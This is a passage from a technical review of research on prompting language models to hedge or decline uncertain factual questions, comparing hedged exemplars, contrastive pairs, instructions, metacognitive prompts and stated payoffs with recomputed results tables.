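Accuracy depended more on where the confidence phrase appeared than on whether it expressed doubt or certainty. Accuracy was 63% when the phrase came before the answer, as in "I think it's Paris", and 80% when it came after, as in "Paris. I think", which is about the same as the 78% without any phrase. A developer who wants tentative answers rather than refusals should probably put the hedge after the answer in each example, at least for a model like GPT-3.

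This experiment doesn't prove that matching the examples to the model's gaps helped. Testing that would require a second prompt with the same questions and the same number of hedges, but with the hedges assigned at random, as Min and colleagues assigned labels. If GPT-3 hedged equally well with both prompts, the matching would make no difference.

LoGU did compare matched and unmatched examples, but in training. Yang and colleagues trained Llama on answers that marked either its own errors or Mistral's. In the first stage, which used only hedged answers, replacing Llama's errors with Mistral's lowered FA on biographies from 58.5% to 46.8%. UA hardly changed on biographies (69.7% and 69.6%) and rose on WildHallu from 44.6% to 48.2%.

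In the second stage, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Mistral's data then lowered every score on all three sets of questions:

| Questions | FA, own data | FA, Mistral's data | UA, own data | UA, Mistral's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 71.4 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 68.1 |
| LongFact | 91.5 | 89.9 | 47.5 | 44.1 |
| WildHallu | 86.0 | 82.7 | 52.8 | 50.6 |

The losses are consistent but small, at 1.6 to 3.4 points. Llama and Mistral probably lack many of the same facts, such as the birth dates of obscure people, so data about one model's errors partly applies to the other. Training used tens of thousands of answers, whereas the prompts contain ten examples, so it is only an inference that matching examples to a model's knowledge gaps also helps in prompts.

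A developer could find suitable examples by testing the model first. *Unc-TTP* (2024) adds possible answers to the prompt and classifies a question as uncertain if this makes the model's own answer inconsistent. These questions were more informative as examples than ones the model answered consistently. But the paper used them to improve task performance, not to teach a model when to hedge.

### The share of examples that hedge

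Mixing confident and hedged examples should make it clearer that doubt is only sometimes appropriate. The most direct test of such a mix is in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models questions from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue that a supplied text may or may not answer. MuSiQue questions require combining information from several paragraphs.

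They tested each model without examples and with two. Either both examples had an answer in the text, or one did and the other had the reply "unanswerable". Some prompts also included an instruction on what to reply if the text didn't contain the answer. The table gives F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, in percent. Results with examples are averages over three sets of examples. The last row, which isn't in the paper, gives the F1 of a model that declines every question. Its recall is 100% and its precision is the share *u* of unanswerable questions, so its F1 is 2*u*/(1 + *u*).

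| Model | Instruction to decline | Examples | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | No | None | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| | No | Two answered | 52.6 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| | No | One answered, one declined | 88.7 | 81.9 | 51.3 |
| | Yes | None | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| | Yes | Two answered | 91.1 | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| | Yes | One answered, one declined | 91.2 | 85.8 | 75.4 |
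| OPT-IML | No | None | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| | No | Two answered | 10.0 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| | No | One answered, one declined | 58.1 | 61.0 | 8.4 |
| | Yes | None | 85.4 | 85.3 | 54.1 |
| | Yes | Two answered | 75.0 | 81.9 | 14.1 |
| | Yes | One answered, one declined | 79.3 | 85.0 | 27.5 |
| Declining every question | | | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

A single example of declining had a large effect when the prompt had no instruction to decline. On Natural Questions, it raised Flan-T5's F1 from 8.6% to 81.9%. But the instruction alone did better than the example for both Flan-T5 and OPT-IML on all three sets of questions. Adding examples to the instruction barely helped Flan-T5 and made OPT-IML worse. A third model, Flan-UL2, gained about five points on MuSiQue when the two mixed examples were added to the instruction, but almost nothing elsewhere.

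F1 doesn't penalize needless refusals much when most questions are unanswerable. On Natural Questions, a model that declined every question would score 81.6%, almost the same as Flan-T5 scored with one example of declining and no instruction. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore also measured how often the models gave exactly the right answer to answerable questions. With two examples, switching from the ordinary prompt to the one with both the instruction and an example of declining lowered this rate on Natural Questions from 66.3% to 55.5% for Flan-T5 and from 65.2% to 48.8% for OPT-IML.

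Averaged over the three models and three sets of questions, adding the instruction reduced correct answers by 6.3 points with examples and 4.9 points without them. The examples generally did little to improve detection of unanswerable questions, and they slightly increased the loss of correct answers.

Examples can also make a model too confident. Two answered examples lowered OPT-IML's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 43.9% to 10.0%. On MuSiQue, they lowered it from 54.1% to 14.1%, even though the prompt told the model to decline unanswerable questions. Llama had the opposite problem, hedging too much after it was given only hedged examples. But Flan-T5 declined more accurately after two answered examples, so not every model simply copies the proportion of answered and hedged examples in its prompt.

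These tests compare only two proportions of declined examples, none and one out of two, so they can't identify the best proportion. Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range with phrases of doubt, which they added to examples below a confidence threshold that they varied from 30% to 90%. Because their examples covered all levels of confidence evenly, the share with a phrase of doubt also rose from about 30% to 90%. Accuracy stayed at around 83%, but they don't report whether GPT-3 hedged more often or more accurately.

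LoGU varied the share of hedged claims in its training answers by rewriting a model's false claims as hedges until the share reached a target of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or until no false claims were left. In the first stage of training, Mistral's FA on biographies was 54.5% at the 20% target, 51.8% at 40%, 52.9% at 60% and 47.0% at 80%. On the other two sets of questions, it varied by less than two points. Yang and colleagues conclude that 20% gives the best FA and UA on all three sets, but FA on WildHallu was slightly higher at 40%, and UA on LongFact was slightly higher at 60%.

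The higher targets were often out of reach. Mistral's LongFact answers contain 28.4 correct claims and 4.55 false ones on average, so hedging every false claim would hedge only about 14% of claims. All four targets would produce nearly the same training answers. For biographies, the limit is about 61%, so the 60% and 80% targets differ less than they seem to. It is hard to see why the 80% target would lower FA by almost six points, unless much of the difference is noise or comes from answers with unusually many errors.

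People who rated the fully trained model's answers found them most helpful with a 20% target, and both helpfulness and fluency declined at 60%. This supports using a modest number of hedges in long answers, but it doesn't show how many of ten short examples should hedge. Mixing confident examples into a prompt about short facts is a reasonable precaution, though these studies haven't tested it directly.

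### The number of examples

More examples give a model more chances to find the pattern, but they also repeat whatever bias the set contains. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's internal uncertainty changes as the number of examples increases, up to 240. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B on easy tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, and on harder logic puzzles about the order of three to seven objects. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the possible answers.

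Accuracy and confidence generally rose with more examples. On the easy tasks, a few examples brought most of the improvement. The logic puzzles needed far more, though Qwen1.5-7B sometimes did about as well with 10 examples as with 240. But in one comparison, uncertainty increased on 8.65% of questions when the prompt had 128 examples.

Wang and colleagues then separated uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge about the task from uncertainty caused by the prompt and the data. Most of the drop in uncertainty was of the first kind. Varied examples reduced this kind, but repeating the same 4 or 10 examples to fill a prompt of similar length did not. The model was learning from the extra information in the examples, not reacting to a longer prompt.

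That kind of learning may not transfer to factual questions. A solved puzzle can help a model solve the next one, but a model can't work out one film's running time from another's. Extra examples could still help a model learn when to hedge, if they were varied and marked the actual gaps in the model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, because their examples contained no hedges and they measured probabilities instead of wording.

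The other experiments give little reason to expect that adding more examples would help much on its own. Flan-T5 needed only one example to start declining unanswerable questions, while GPT-3 was still poor at choosing where to hedge after 48. But these experiments used different tasks and models. A direct test would keep the share of hedged examples fixed and increase the total number of examples from 2 to 10 to 50.

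### Similar subjects and lengths

Min and colleagues found that the kind of text and the format matter, which suggests that examples should resemble the questions a model will get. The case for matching length is strongest. Examples that are all one-line expressions of ignorance don't show the model how to hedge one detail and state the rest, while hedged biographies don't show it what to do when the doubtful fact is the whole answer.

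The exemplar printed in LoGU asks for a paragraph on what the model knows about the platform, almost exactly the wording of the WildHallu questions. Paired exemplars gave Llama its highest FA on WildHallu, as we would expect if this similarity helped, but they also did so on biographies. Mistral made more errors on WildHallu with exemplars than without them. LoGU didn't vary how closely the examples matched the questions, so these results can't show whether similarity helped.

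The choice of examples can matter a great deal even when they come from the benchmark being tested, as they did in Slobodkin and colleagues' study. With two answered examples and no instruction to decline, Flan-T5's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 had a standard deviation of 11.7 points across three sets of examples. With the instruction and one declined example, the standard deviation was 1.0 point. A clear instruction seems to make the result depend less on the choice of examples, though OPT-IML's score on MuSiQue still had a standard deviation of 8.0 points.

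*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* cites earlier work that identifies the choice of examples as the most important influence on in-context learning. LoGU and UNCLE do not report results for alternative examples, so their rankings could partly reflect the ones they used.

### The model

The same examples can help one model and hurt another, as the hedged examples did with Mistral and Llama on UNCLE's short questions. Neither LoGU nor UNCLE explains why.

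Model size alone is a poor predictor of whether examples help. Examples harmed OPT-IML most, although it has 30 billion weights, compared with 11 billion for Flan-T5 and 20 billion for Flan-UL2. Slobodkin and colleagues also found that all three models held information about whether a question was answerable, even when they tried to answer one that wasn't. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity as it produced the first word of its reply. With the ordinary prompt and no examples, the classifier's F1 on the three sets of questions was 78% to 90% for Flan-T5 and 76% to 86% for OPT-IML, while the models' own replies scored at most 44%.

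The models also used this information. Removing it from Flan-UL2's internal activity on SQuAD 2.0 lowered the F1 of the model's replies from 50.1% to 31.2%. A single example of declining to answer may have worked so well for Flan-T5 because the model could already recognize many unanswerable questions and needed only to be shown that it could decline. OPT-IML held similar information, but its replies depended more on the examples than on the texts.

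That ability may not carry over to facts the model recalls from memory. If it can't distinguish the facts it recalls correctly from those it doesn't, examples can make it more likely to express doubt, but not better at choosing which answers to doubt.

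## Does showing a confident and an uncertain answer side by side teach when to hedge?

Paired exemplars give the model both a confident and an uncertain answer to each sample question. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues say the goal is to teach the model "to differentiate between these two", while the stated aim in UNCLE is to teach models "when to express uncertainty". These are different skills. A model can tell the two answers apart just by detecting a phrase such as "I am not sure", but to know when to hedge, it has to determine which kind of answer a new question calls for. A pair can't show that on its own because both answers are to the same question.

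### Paired against hedged exemplars

Comparing pairs with hedged exemplars is the right way to isolate the effect of pairing, because both prompts have an instruction and ten examples. In LoGU, pairs gave higher FA in four of the six combinations of model and question set, but lower UA in four of the six. Averaged over all six, FA was 0.7 points higher with pairs and UA was 5.5 points lower.

UA fell most in Llama's biographies, from 69.1% to 46.3%, while FA rose from 58.7% to 60.6%. On WildHallu, pairs raised Llama's FA by 3.8 points but left UA at about 48%, so better-placed hedges probably didn't cause the gain. Llama also made fewer unhedged claims, about 14.6 per answer instead of 17.3.

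LoGU is not a clean test of pairing, because the only pair it prints contrasts a short answer with a long one, and neither contains a hedge. In UNCLE, where the results are less mixed, pairs lowered EA by 0.5 to 8.0 points and also lowered UA, for both models in both formats.

EA and UA both depend partly on how often a model hedges. An odds ratio gives a better idea of whether the hedges are in the right places:

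$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{UUR}/(1-\text{UUR})}{h/(1-h)}$$

Here *h* is the share of known facts that the model hedges. Random hedging gives an odds ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means that the model hedges unknown facts more often than known ones. With hedged exemplars, Mistral hedged 58.1% of unknown facts and about 32% of known ones in its short answers, for an odds ratio of 2.9. With pairs, it hedged 16.0% of unknown facts and about 14% of known ones, for an odds ratio of 1.2.

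The next table gives the results for each model and format. The hedge counts and odds ratios are calculated from the published scores.

| Model and format | Hedges per 1,000 facts, hedged exemplars | Hedges per 1,000 facts, pairs | Odds ratio, hedged exemplars | Odds ratio, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, paragraphs | 75 | 86 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama, short answers | 801 | 877 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral, paragraphs | 58 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
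| Mistral, short answers | 431 | 146 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Pairing confident and uncertain answers made the hedges less selective in three cases and made no clear difference in the fourth. Because the published scores are slightly inconsistent, Llama's 2.1 could be as low as 1.7 and Mistral's 2.9 as low as 2.5, but neither lower score would change this result.

In short answers, contrastive pairs made Llama hedge more and Mistral hedge less. Llama hedged on 76 more facts per 1,000, including 23 more unknown facts. Adding 76 hedges at random to the facts it was still stating would have covered about 20 unknown ones. Mistral hedged on 285 fewer facts per 1,000. Unknown facts made up about 61% of this net drop but only 45% of the remaining hedges, although a model that hedges less should drop its least justified hedges first.

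Research on refusals also separates how often a model refuses from how well it chooses which questions to refuse. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* measures how well a model chooses with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between its probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the probability of refusal always rises with the probability of error, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

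The researchers gave five models four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Between the runs with the most and the fewest refusals, the refusal rate changed by an average of 98% of its mean, while the index changed by 7%. The 7% figure is low partly because increases and decreases cancel out. The index fell by 19% for one Qwen model and rose by 42% for Gemma-3-12B, and the average change is about 18% if we ignore direction. Even so, the prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused, much as the pairs mostly changed how readily Llama hedged in short answers.

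### A case the pairs may not show

The results may be poor because the pairs never show a question for which confidence is right. The descriptions suggest that the uncertain answer is the good one in all ten pairs. If so, the pairs fit the rule "always hedge" just as well as ten hedged exemplars do. Marking the confident answers as bad may even strengthen the impression that confidence is always a mistake.

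The argument applies most directly to short answers. A good biography can show both confidence and doubt on its own, by stating a botanist's nationality plainly and hedging her date of birth. Putting a bad answer beside it adds only the date that the model should not have stated, and a model that can reliably give the correct date doesn't need to leave it out.

Mistral's short answers are the main problem for this explanation. If Mistral had learned to always hedge, it should have hedged more with pairs, but it hedged only about a third as often. It may have copied the confident answers even though they were marked as bad. Half of the sample answers in pairs are confident, while none of the hedged exemplars are meant to be.

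The order of the answers could contribute. In the printed templates, the bad answer comes last, so a confident answer would come immediately before each new question. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 is biased toward answers near the end of the prompt, which would then favor confidence. The labels may have influenced Llama more. Reversing the order would test this, but neither study reports such a test. The order used in the experiments is also uncertain, because the text of both papers, unlike the templates, lists the confident answer first.

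### Examples of both kinds

A prompt can rule out "always hedge" by including questions that the model can answer. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, wrote such prompts for several sizes of Google's T5 and PaLM models. They tested each model first to choose the questions. They included a question with its answer if the model got it right in several trial prompts, and with "I don't know" (for T5) or "?" (for PaLM) if the model failed in most of them.

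For example, in the prompt for PaLM 8B, the sample answer to a question about where the Hudson River ends is "The Atlantic Ocean", and the sample answer to a question about the year Hampshire was officially named is "?". Two of the prompt's seven sample answers are question marks. In the standard prompts for the other models, the share of declined questions ranges from one in eight to three in nine.

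Li and colleagues used these prompts to record what each model knew before training it further. They don't report how often the models declined to answer or whether they were right to, so the prompts illustrate the design but don't show whether it works.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) ran the closest test of a mixed set in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They told each model to hedge uncertain answers, either with no examples or with four. Two examples were plain answers to questions on which that model was certain, and two were hedged answers to questions on which it was not. The results with examples are averages over three random selections of examples.

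The study measures faithful calibration, the agreement between how decisively a model words a claim and how consistently it makes that claim. To measure consistency, the researchers sampled 20 more answers to each question and calculated the share that didn't contradict the first. The score for one answer is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{consistency}|$$

If 8 of the 20 samples contradict an answer, its consistency is 0.6. The answer scores 0.6 if the model states it with full decisiveness and 1 if the model hedges it to convey 60% confidence. The final score gives equal weight to each level of consistency, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. The table shows this score for PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, and for Natural Questions.

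| Model | PopQA, instruction | PopQA, with examples | Natural Questions, instruction | Natural Questions, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The examples raised the score in five of the ten comparisons and lowered it in four. GPT-4 improved on PopQA. The instruction had raised Gemini Ultra's score on both sets of questions, but with the examples it fell back to about 0.54, its score with no request for uncertainty. Showing a model both confident and uncertain answers is evidently not enough to make it hedge in the right places. Zhou and colleagues found much the same with GPT-3 and 48 mixed examples.

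These results don't rule out the missing case as a cause of Llama's over-hedging. Yona and colleagues didn't test a set of examples in which every answer was hedged, so mixed examples could still be better than the kind used in UNCLE. Their score also leaves out questions that a model declined to answer (about 10% with the instruction and 8% with examples), so a model gets no credit for declining a question it would have got wrong.

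A stronger contrast would include some pairs where the bad answer invents a fact and others where it hedges needlessly. For the botanist, the good answer would hedge the date of birth and the bad one would invent it. For "What is the capital of France?", the good answer would be "Paris" and the bad one "I am not sure". The second pair marks over-hedging as a mistake, which neither a hedged exemplar nor an ordinary mixed set does. Another option is to add a third answer, also marked as bad, that hedges something the model knows. Yang and colleagues created over-hedged answers like this for LoGU's preference training, but they don't describe using them in prompts.

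Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly. A test on UNCLE's short questions could compare ten one-way pairs with five pairs in each direction, under the same instruction. If the missing case causes the over-hedging, the two-way pairs should lead Llama to confidently state far more of the facts it knows. It should also still hedge most of the facts it doesn't know, because otherwise the new pairs would only have made it hedge less overall.

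### Good and bad examples in other tasks

Contrasting examples have worked much better in reasoning tasks. In chain-of-thought prompting, each example shows the steps that lead to its answer. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a wrong explanation beside each correct one. One example is about how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The correct explanation leads to 624, and the wrong one, which has the same sentences with the numbers shuffled, leads to 12.

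They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with four examples per prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Correct and wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 27.4 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| AQuA (arithmetic) | 29.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | 11.2 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 69.3 | 67.2 | 81.6 |
| ASDIV (arithmetic) | 75.8 | 70.8 | 84.4 |
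| Bamboogle (factual) | 12.0 | 40.8 | 56.8 |
| StrategyQA (factual) | 59.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

Adding wrong explanations to the correct ones raised accuracy by 4 to 16 points. On SVAMP, ASDIV and StrategyQA, part of this gain only made up for a loss, because prompts with correct reasoning alone did worse than prompts with answers and no reasoning. The results are for one model. The study also had no prompt with two correct explanations per question, so some of the improvement could come from the extra explanation rather than the contrast.

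The type of mistake also mattered. In a preliminary test on GSM8K and Bamboogle, average accuracy was 55.0% with correct reasoning alone. Adding wrong explanations raised it to 60.8% when they contained logical mistakes but were otherwise coherent and relevant, and to between 64.3% and 66.6% when their parts were out of order or irrelevant to the question. The mistakes that helped most were the ones most visible in the text. An invented date of birth is more like a logical mistake in a coherent explanation, since it reads as smoothly as a true one.

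GPT-3.5 probably did not learn to reason validly from the contrast. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) replaced the reasoning in every example with invalid steps, and Chia and colleagues cite it as evidence that such examples can work about as well as valid ones. Like Min and colleagues' results with random labels, this suggests that much of an example's benefit comes from its form.

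The gains in reasoning are weak evidence that pairs can teach a model when to hedge. A model should always imitate the correct reasoning in a pair, but it should hedge only on some questions. If it always imitates the hedged answer, it will hedge on facts it knows.

The mistakes in handwritten pairs may also be ones the model would never make. *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners* (2024) avoids this by having the model generate an incorrect answer to each new problem, with no hand-labeled examples, and reports that this helps on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. A similar prompt for factual questions could ask the model for a confident answer and a hedged one, then have it choose between them. Both answers would then be about the fact in question, but the model would still need some way to tell whether the confident one was true.

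## Can a better-worded prompt do more without examples?

Worked examples, whether hedged answers or contrastive pairs, mainly changed how often models hedged and did much less to help them hedge on the right facts. But an instruction without examples can be far more specific than the short ones in LoGU and UNCLE. Researchers have tried describing how an answer's wording should match the model's confidence, stating the penalty for a wrong answer, offering "Unknown" as an answer, and having the model revise a draft.

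### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested many ways of asking models to hedge. It used the faithfulness score from Yona and colleagues, which compares a claim's decisiveness with the model's consistency. The paper averaged this score over all the claims in an answer, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate decisiveness.

Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama was "possibly born in 1961", and the judge rates its decisiveness at 0.6. If 18 of 20 further answers agree on 1961, the model's confidence is 0.9, and the claim scores 1 − |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.7. A plain statement, with a decisiveness of 1, would have scored 0.9. The hedge lowers the score because it conveys more doubt than the model's answers show. If only 12 of the 20 had agreed, the hedged claim would have scored 1.

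The 16 models in the study averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions when the prompt didn't ask for uncertainty. Most of these averages were no better than the score of about 0.5 that a model would get by always sounding certain. The researchers then tried four short instructions, including one to "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging" and another to express doubt as a human would. The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best instruction for each model and question set. No single instruction was best throughout, and the researchers chose the best one after seeing the scores, so the reported gain is larger than a developer could expect.

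Liu and colleagues next added 12 more elaborate strategies to the first of these instructions and tested them on five models and three sets of factual questions. The table shows some of the results. The averages in the last column aren't in the paper.

| Strategy | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction only | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
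| Examples | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Examples with reasoning | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Detailed instruction | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Reward for faithful wording | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Draft and revise | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

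Examples helped four of the five models but not Llama-3.1-8B, a close successor to the Llama model that over-hedged in UNCLE. A detailed instruction without examples did slightly better on average than examples alone, and examples with written-out reasoning did best. The better strategies differ by only a point or two, and the researchers had picked the best of five to ten wordings for each strategy, so their ranking is weak evidence of which works best.

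### Telling the model that it knows its own mind

Liu and colleagues' method, also called MetaFaith, borrows from the psychology of metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. The researchers give GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet a master prompt that describes a metacognitive strategy, and that model writes standing instructions for another model, which will answer the questions. The developer places these instructions before the conversation with the second model.

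In one strategy, the model writes down reflections on its confidence before it answers. In another, the instructions describe the model as an agent that is highly sensitive to how sure it is. The strategy with the best results combines this description with sample phrases for expressing doubt, so it isn't entirely free of examples, though these are phrases rather than questions with answers.

Across 14 models and ten sets of questions, the combined strategy raised the average faithfulness score by up to 0.30 compared with no request and by up to 0.24 compared with the short instruction. The exact wording mattered little, since 20 different prompts for the same strategy gave nearly the same scores. People preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the short instruction 83% of the time.

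The next table separates the two ingredients on PopQA. GPT-4o wrote all the prompts except the short instruction.

| Model | Short instruction | Phrases only | Self-description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The metacognitive description helps, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is crucial, but the phrases alone produced between 46% and 84% of the full gain. Much of the benefit may come from any long, explicit instructions that make hedging seem normal.

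There is a more serious problem with reading these scores as self-knowledge. Suppose a model worded every claim at half strength, with a decisiveness of 0.5, whatever its actual confidence. Because the score weights all levels of confidence equally, the average error would be

$$\int_0^1 |0.5 - v|\,dv = 0.25$$

and the model would score 0.75, as high as any in the table. A model can therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 simply by sounding less sure about everything. The preference of the human raters suggests that MetaFaith's answers were better than uniformly vague ones, but it isn't a direct test. A better one would be to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence from one answer to the next. For the short instructions, Liu and colleagues did compare the two across question sets, and for most models the correlation was weak. They scored MetaFaith itself only by average faithfulness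 and accuracy.

Accuracy stayed about the same as with the short instruction, so MetaFaith changed how the models worded their answers but not how many they got right. A faithfully worded answer can still be false. If a model gives the same wrong birth date in all 20 further answers, stating that date as plain fact earns a perfect faithfulness score. Fact-and-Reflection, an earlier prompting method, aims to match confidence to correctness, but it made the wording less faithful. It has a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, and faithfulness scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29.

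### Stating what a wrong answer costs

"If you are uncertain" leaves open how uncertain the model has to be. A stated penalty can settle this. Under the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty of *L* points for an error, a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* by answering. This is better than the zero points for abstaining when

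$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence level *t*, we set the right-hand side equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A penalty of 1 point puts the cut-off at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The rule works only if the model has a reasonable estimate of *p* and acts on it.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on short factual questions in *I-CALM*, with a reward for abstaining as well as a penalty for errors. The prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The expected score for answering with confidence *p* is *p* − (1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.4 only when *p* is above 70%. A penalty of 2.33 points with no reward for abstaining gives the same cut-off.

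The model must also give its confidence in its answer as a number from 0 to 1. Five general principles complete the prompt: the model should be truthful, humble and clear, assume nothing without evidence, and take responsibility for its words.

The table compares this prompt with a direct question and with a prompt that only adds permission to say "I don't know". The results are for 1,000 PopQA questions, calculated from the published rates. The last column applies the payoffs stated in the I-CALM prompt to all three prompts, although the other two did not include them.

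| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Direct question | 453 | 517 | 30 | −52 |
| | Permission to decline | 226 | 64 | 710 | 446 |
| | I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 338 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Direct question | 555 | 444 | 1 | 112 |
| | Permission to decline | 475 | 229 | 296 | 365 |
| | I-CALM | 479 | 227 | 294 | 369 |
| Llama-3-8B | Direct question | 305 | 658 | 37 | −338 |
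| | Permission to decline | 2 | 0 | 998 | 401 |
| | I-CALM | 217 | 230 | 553 | 208 |

I-CALM removed about half to two-thirds of the errors and kept 71% to 86% of the correct answers. The Llama result stands out because LoGU and UNCLE used the same model. With I-CALM, Llama lost 0.21 correct answers for each error removed compared with the direct question, less than half the 0.46 it would have lost by declining at random. On UNCLE's short questions, hedged exemplars were only about 9% better than random for this model. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, but the contrast is large.

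When simply given permission to decline, Llama responded "I don't know" to 99.8% of the PopQA questions, whereas UNCLE's instruction had made it hedge only about 2% of its short answers. PopQA is harder, but the prompt's format probably explains more of the difference. The prompt spelled out the words "I don't know" and then requested a best guess in the same response, so Llama could decline and still answer. I-CALM's prompt also allowed this, so none of these results shows how often a model would decline if declining meant giving no answer.

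For Gemini, the payoffs and principles added almost nothing to simple permission. For GPT-5 mini, they made the model answer almost twice as many questions, with more right answers and also more wrong ones. (The paper's appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier of GPT-5.5, which leaves some doubt about the exact model.)

### Does the model do the arithmetic?

With I-CALM, all three models scored below the 400 points each would have earned by saying "I don't know" to every question. To beat that total, more than 70% of their answers had to be right, but only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's, 67.8% of Gemini's and 48.5% of Llama's were. Part of the problem was that Llama's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average, and a model that is nearly certain of everything will answer whatever the penalty is.

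Zong and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini extreme payoffs. The third column below shows the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. The last column is calculated from the published error rates because the paper's summary of this test gives a share for the first row that conflicts with its fuller results. The scores in that row match those for the prompt without the five principles.

| Payoffs for right / wrong | Payoff for "I don't know" | Answer if confidence is above | Questions answered |
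|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +100 / −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% |
| +1 / −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| +1 / −1 | +40 | never | 43% |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold made no difference. Even when "I don't know" was worth 40 times as much as a correct answer, GPT-5 mini still answered more than 40% of the questions. It evidently treated the payoffs as a loose hint about whether declining was welcome, and responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. The researchers set the model to minimal reasoning, so one allowed to reason more might follow the numbers more closely.

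The payoffs nonetheless helped, as did the other two parts of the prompt. Zong and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured how well GPT-5 mini chose when to refuse. The score is the share of wrong guesses it withheld minus the share of right guesses it withheld, so random refusals score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

| GPT-5 mini's prompt | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Aim of refusals |
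|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Asking for a confidence figure stopped the model from declining three-quarters of the questions. This suggests a simpler approach, where the model answers every question with a confidence figure and software discards the least confident answers. When Zong and colleagues used this approach and kept the same number of answers as I-CALM gave, GPT-5 mini's error rate was 32.3%, compared with 35.5% with I-CALM. Gemini did slightly better with I-CALM (32.2% against 33.0%), and Llama did clearly better with it (51.5% against 57.1%).

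The paper's headline figure, a 28.7% average improvement in how well models chose which questions to refuse, averages an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama. Results were also weaker on SimpleQA-Verified, a harder test. GPT-5 mini got 87.3% of its answers wrong when asked directly and 87.1% wrong with I-CALM, although with I-CALM it declined about a quarter of the questions.

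### Offering "Unknown" as an answer

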